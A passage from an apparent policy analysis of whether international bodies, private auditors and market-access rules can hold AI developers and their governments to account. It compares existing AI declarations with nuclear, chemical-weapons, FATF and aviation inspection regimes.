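A private auditor usually depends on the developer. Under the White House accord, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to accept narrow questions. Desai's proposals, especially the disclosure of commercial ties, would help with this but not with secrecy orders, which accreditation cannot override. Auditors with government contracts may also be less independent of the state than they appear.

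Dividing control of the audit would work better than giving all of it to either kind of auditor. For example, MiniMax could pay into a fund run by its foreign customers, who would choose an auditor in a third country and decide what questions it should answer. The contract could fix a publication date and let MiniMax add a reply but not remove a finding. MiniMax could still refuse access to its servers, and the Chinese government could still order it to, but the auditor could publish the fact that access was refused.

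## Whether international bodies can hold developers to account

A developer's foreign customers can audit it only if it agrees to a contract, whereas a treaty can oblige a government to let inspectors in. Several international AI bodies and declarations have appeared since 2024. Whether they make developers more accountable depends on what they can do when a developer, or the government behind it, doesn't want to cooperate.

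### Five tests of accountability

Suppose an international body suspects that a company has secretly given users' chats to its government. To hold the company to account, the body would need five things:

- A duty to disclose. The company has to hand over specified information, such as its records of data transfers, even if it would rather not.
- A right of access. The body can examine the servers and logs itself instead of relying on what the company sends.
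- Competent inspectors, with the skill and the time to understand what they find.
- Publication without the inspected state's consent. Otherwise the government that received the chats could block the report.
- A consequence for failure. The company or its government loses something if it refuses access or breaks the rules.

A body that lacks some of these can still be useful, but it can't hold developers to account. If its only power is to require disclosure, it can collect developers' answers but can't check them. A body with excellent inspectors that needs the state's permission to publish can help a government correct a mistake, but it can't expose an order the government gave.

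States join international bodies, but companies train the models, and a treaty normally imposes duties on a company only through its own country's law. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights covers AI use by the public sector, including companies acting for it. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, the convention does not explicitly cover private use, which it leaves to individual states. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, noted in August that no state had yet ratified the convention.

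Relying on national law is reasonable when the concern is a careless company, but if the state may be directing the company, the government that is supposed to enforce the rules is also under suspicion.

### What the existing bodies can do

No current AI body or declaration gives anyone a right of access or sets a penalty for refusing it.

| Body or declaration | Duty to disclose | Right of access | Competent inspectors | Publication without the state's consent | Consequence for failure |
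|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | None | None | Yes, in its members' institutes | Members publish joint tests, but none has examined state direction | None |
| UN scientific panel | None | None | Experts, who review existing research | Yes, for its reports on that research | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | None | None | The co-chairs write a summary of the discussion | None |
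| World AI Cooperation Organization | None among its listed functions | None among its listed functions | None | It has no inspections to report | None for developers |
| Seoul commitments | A promise to publish a safety framework | None | None | Companies publish about themselves | None |
| Paris Call | A promise to disclose abilities, limits and known risks | A promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Independent evaluators, not yet named | A promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings | None |

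Of the international bodies, the Network comes closest to having inspectors. UK AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

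The network's joint tests are mainly experiments in how to test. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first, in which American, British and Singaporean teams gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same three public tests in late 2024. The tests covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The teams met weekly, recorded choices such as the temperature setting and maximum answer length, and compared how these affected the results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer).

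Small choices in test settings can change a model's scores, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2. If laboratories in several countries have already agreed on the settings, a developer can less easily blame a bad result on the tester.

The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Auditors of state-aligned answers face much the same problem, since Chinese models often answer differently in Chinese and English. The third exercise tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States is not on the published list of participants for either exercise.

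In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators, whom it calls "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" (NAAIMES, 2026). It cannot get those evaluators access to a developer's closed models. The first joint test needed no permission because Llama's weights were public. For closed models, each member makes its own arrangements. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI, for instance, has agreements to test models before release with OpenAI and Anthropic, and since May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Two governments, rather than the Network, also carried out the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

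The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Their job is to summarise existing research in a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and their remit excludes military AI.

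The panel can therefore report what researchers have found about censorship in DeepSeek's models, but it has no power to ask DeepSeek for anything. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs also declined to recommend policies when the panel presented its first report in July 2026, because they thought this would politicise its evidence.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days. Its agenda includes "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight", but only as a subject for discussion. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 member states and followed more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That may help to explain why governments have not given the UN any inspectors. So far the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more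 session, in New York in May 2027.

### China's new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories by the end of the month, including Iran and Vietnam.

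In November the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement, making China the first of the founding members, by then 38, to ratify it. Magliveras explains that the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. It had apparently not taken effect by early December.

WAICO's listed functions include training, matching members' needs with suppliers, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development, but not inspecting developers. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a commitment to respect national sovereignty, which a member could cite against any inspection it didn't want.

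China would not have a formal veto, however. WAICO's Council tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, a motion passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would make a quorum and as few as 18 votes could carry a decision. So a majority could in theory set up a working group on testing, which might be useful to members with no testing institute of their own. But the Council can also accept money from companies, provided it doesn't distort the organisation's purposes, so a developer could help pay for a body that was testing its models.

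Kenya belongs to the Network and has also signed the WAICO agreement, so a country can take part in both. But membership in either body does not require a company in Nairobi, or DeepSeek in Hangzhou, to show its server logs to anyone.

### Companies' promises in Seoul and Paris

Companies sign some declarations themselves, which avoids the problem of reaching them through a state. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

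Many of the companies did publish frameworks, though only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one at the time of signing. By the end of 2025, METR had counted twelve, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and South Korea's Naver. xAI produced only a draft by the deadline, then missed its own date for the final version.

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only company from mainland China among the original 16. It had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. Zhipu's signature did not commit the Chinese government, because China attended the summit but did not join the ministerial statement that other governments issued there.

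Publishing a framework was also easier than keeping to it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since backed away from earlier pledges to pause. The Seoul commitments contain no formal penalty, so no company has faced one for breaking them.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes further by committing policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating leading models (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The full version, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds promises to share information about serious incidents and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Signatories will also build a public collection of test methods and results.

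The promise about outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside auditors today could continue to refuse them and plausibly say it had kept its promise.

The text also commits signatories to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. If a developer takes orders from one of these authorities, that authority would be overseeing conduct it is suspected of ordering. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about "systemic risks", which might help an engineer who knows of a dangerous model, but the text does not suspend the laws that keep government orders secret.

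Published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration was open to new signatories. That may explain the extra states on the Dutch list, but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on Stanciuc's. Neither list includes a Chinese developer, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc also reports that the French group CeSIA criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement power.

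### Two proposals

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the scientific panel's report in July (UN News, 2026). Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He can propose such a framework, but only states can give it inspectors.

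Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and bad actors cannot get the technology. UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

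The G20 is a good forum in one respect, because both the United States and China belong to it. But it has no permanent staff and cannot bind its members. To pass the five tests, the compact will have to specify whose experts may check a developer, what they may see, and what happens to a developer that turns them away. The announcement does not address any of these points, and it does not address government orders to developers either.

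### How other regimes get inspectors in

States have accepted outside inspection in other fields, including some where they have a great deal to hide.

| Regime | What inspectors examine | How they get in | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | A state's nuclear material and facilities | An agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many states have extended to cover undeclared places | A report to the UN Security Council |
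| Chemical-weapons challenge inspections | Any place in a member state that another member suspects | The treaty gives the inspected state no right to refuse | Loss of rights in the organisation, and referral to the UN |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A country's laws against money laundering, and how well they work | Members agree to let officials from other countries review them and visit | Public listing as a risk |
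| Aviation audits | A country's supervision of its airlines | An agreement with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Other countries can restrict its airlines |

The IAEA's inspectors use seals, cameras and samples to check each state's declarations. The agency can also ask to see undeclared sites, as it did in North Korea in February 1993, after samples suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused, and within weeks the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. Broad sanctions followed in 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. The inspectors had shown by April 1993 that something was wrong, but the consequences depended on governments that didn't agree on what to do.

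Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" should also keep in mind that full nuclear safeguards apply only to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, are recognised nuclear powers and volunteer just some of their civilian sites for inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the strongest formal right of access. A member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected state may negotiate what inspectors see inside the site to protect unrelated secrets, and it can cover equipment and log off computers. At an AI company, those measures would block access to much of what inspectors need to examine.

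In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. Perhaps the threat of one deterred cheating, or perhaps governments feared embarrassment over a mistaken accusation and retaliation for a correct one. Routine inspections do take place, and they include commercial chemical plants because each member has to pass laws that make its companies cooperate. The AI agreements don't require states to do the same for developers.

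The chemical-weapons organisation can also publish findings over a state's objections. Syria refused to deal with the team investigating who had carried out chemical attacks there. The team used samples, interviews and other evidence, and in April 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three of the attacks. A year later the organisation's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

The Financial Action Task Force sends officials and experts from other countries to judge a country's laws and how well it enforces them. It publishes the reports and keeps lists of countries with serious weaknesses, whether or not they are members. Banks then treat business with a listed country as riskier. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being on the milder "grey list" reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of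 its GDP.

Even powerful states submit to peer review by the FATF, which published its report on the United States in 2016 and on China in 2019. In the American report, the FATF criticised how easily people could hide behind anonymous companies. This helped lead Congress to pass a law in 2021 that required companies to name their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

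ICAO also examines the supervisor instead of each airline. In 2015 it found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation authority and made them public when Thailand did not fix them in time. ICAO imposed no penalties itself, but after its announcement Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States barred them from opening new routes there. Thailand reorganised its authority, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

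### What carries over to software

Nuclear accounting works because nuclear material can't be copied. An inspector takes the opening stock of plutonium, adds what arrived, subtracts what left, and compares the result with what is in the store. If someone has taken eight kilograms without recording it, the amount on which the IAEA bases its checks, the store will be eight kilograms short.

When someone steals a copy of a model or secretly alters one, nothing goes missing. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits each its weights take up about 671 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy them in about nine minutes and leave the original in place. Altering a model's behavior by changing its system prompt takes seconds.

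Chips and electricity are easier to count, so inspectors could use them to look for large undeclared training runs. But adding an instruction about Taiwan, or copying a few hundred users' chats, takes far too little extra computing to show up in those counts.

The notice periods used in chemical weapons inspections would also work poorly for AI audits. In a challenge inspection, the state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team arrives and then has up to 108 hours to admit it to the site. Chemical residues can survive those five days, but a developer would have time to remove an undisclosed system prompt. Software evidence therefore has to be secured before anyone announces a visit. A developer could send an outside body a hash of its system prompts, filters and access logs every hour, and use attestation to support its account of what was running. Neither measure would reveal a log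 that the developer had never declared.

Chemical weapons inspectors negotiate with the inspected side over what can be hidden from view, and this is a more useful precedent. AI developers already worry about theft of their model weights, and a treaty could settle in advance what an inspector sees, in what kind of room, and who resolves disagreements.

Peer review of governments probably carries over best to AI. Laws and regulators change much more slowly than models, so a review would stay useful for much longer than a test of one model. Reviewers from several countries could ask China, the United States and Britain whether an official can order a developer to change an answer, whether a judge has to approve a demand for chats, and whether the company may ever tell its users. They could publish the replies beside the text of the laws and grade each country. The review would measure each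 state's power to give secret orders, which none of the AI bodies now does, though it would not uncover the orders themselves.

### What joining has achieved so far

Supporters of international bodies argue that nobody can enforce a standard until people agree how to measure compliance. They say these bodies let testers in different countries learn one another's methods and give states without a testing institute a say in what counts as a problem. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said at WAICO's launch, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Supporters also argue that promises matter even when they aren't binding, because critics can quote them.

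There is some evidence that international bodies can hold developers to account. The Network produced shared methods. After the Seoul summit, the number of companies with safety frameworks rose from three to twelve, though new laws and customers' questions may have contributed. Anyone can also now point out that Zhipu failed to keep a specific promise by its deadline, which is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about secrecy.

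But the embarrassment has not led Zhipu to produce a framework. Nonprofit groups also had to do the counting, because the governments that announced the commitments gave nobody the job of enforcing them. Shared methods don't help much with state direction until somebody uses them to test for it. The Network's three joint tests covered general ability, safety rules and agents. As far as their published descriptions show, none examined whether a model favours a government, although the members have the skills to do so.

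Critics think joining can be worse than useless, because a company or state looks responsible without being scrutinised. WAICO lets China present itself as a leader in AI governance while its developers have no obligations to the organisation. The Paris Call lets a company claim it supports independent evaluation while deciding for itself when evaluation is appropriate. Mistral signed in both Seoul and Paris, and came last overall in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

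The American government makes a related objection. Its representative said at the UN that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, the Inquirer reports, and complained that the panel's members had not been chosen transparently. Guterres replied that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. The resolution gives the panel no authority over any country's AI, so it does not require the United States to cede any.

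The critics are right about the lack of scrutiny, but it is harder to show that membership has shielded any developer. There is no clear case on record of a regulator or customer relaxing its checks because a developer was a signatory. Zhipu's signature did not stop the United States from adding it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, in January 2025. Nor did it stop CAISI from testing its models or the institute from giving it poor grades. WAICO is too new to have protected any developer. Buyers who cannot test a model are probably most at risk, because they may assume that a signatory's models have been inspected.

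People who favour using market access to hold developers to account point out that a developer can ignore a declaration but not the loss of its customers. Just Security recommends that the United States turn its test results into standards for the models that American companies host. Such standards can become requirements without a treaty. Just Security cites American guidelines for protecting sensitive government information, which began as voluntary advice and became a condition of defence contracts.

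The best-supported view is that the threat of losing market access can secure cooperation with outside regulators. DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's regulator while its app was unavailable in South Korean app stores, and Beijing let American inspectors into Chinese accounting firms when Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. No declaration on AI has secured comparable access. The EU's powers over general-purpose models also depend on developers wanting access to its market.

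However, market pressure works only if the developer wants access to the market and can meet the condition for it. Adding Zhipu to the Entity List did not make it more open and was not meant to. Washington listed the company for helping to modernise China's military, so publishing a safety framework would not have got it off the list. *Just Security* cites the 2024 American ban on the Russian security company Kaspersky as a model for banning Chinese developers. That ban was based on Russia's power over the company, regardless of how well its software performed. A developer facing the same rule would have no reason to admit auditors, because their findings could not change the outcome.

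Restrictions also do little about weights that people have already downloaded. A small country has little leverage over developers. DeepSeek changed its app for South Korea, but it might leave Togo rather than make similar changes there.

Aviation avoids some of these problems by having an international body do the audit and leaving the penalty to countries that control access to valuable markets. AI could have a similar arrangement without a new treaty. Countries in the Network could agree on one set of tests, publish the results together, and let only developers that admit an approved auditor sell hosted services to their public bodies. Togo could then buy on the same terms as France. The rule would have to apply to OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, which may be why the Network's American member would hesitate.

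Such a rule could not make the Chinese or US government open its intelligence files. A developer might fail only because its government had forbidden it to admit the auditor, which would be hard on an honest company. But the refusal would be public, and the company would lose sales because of its own government's decision.
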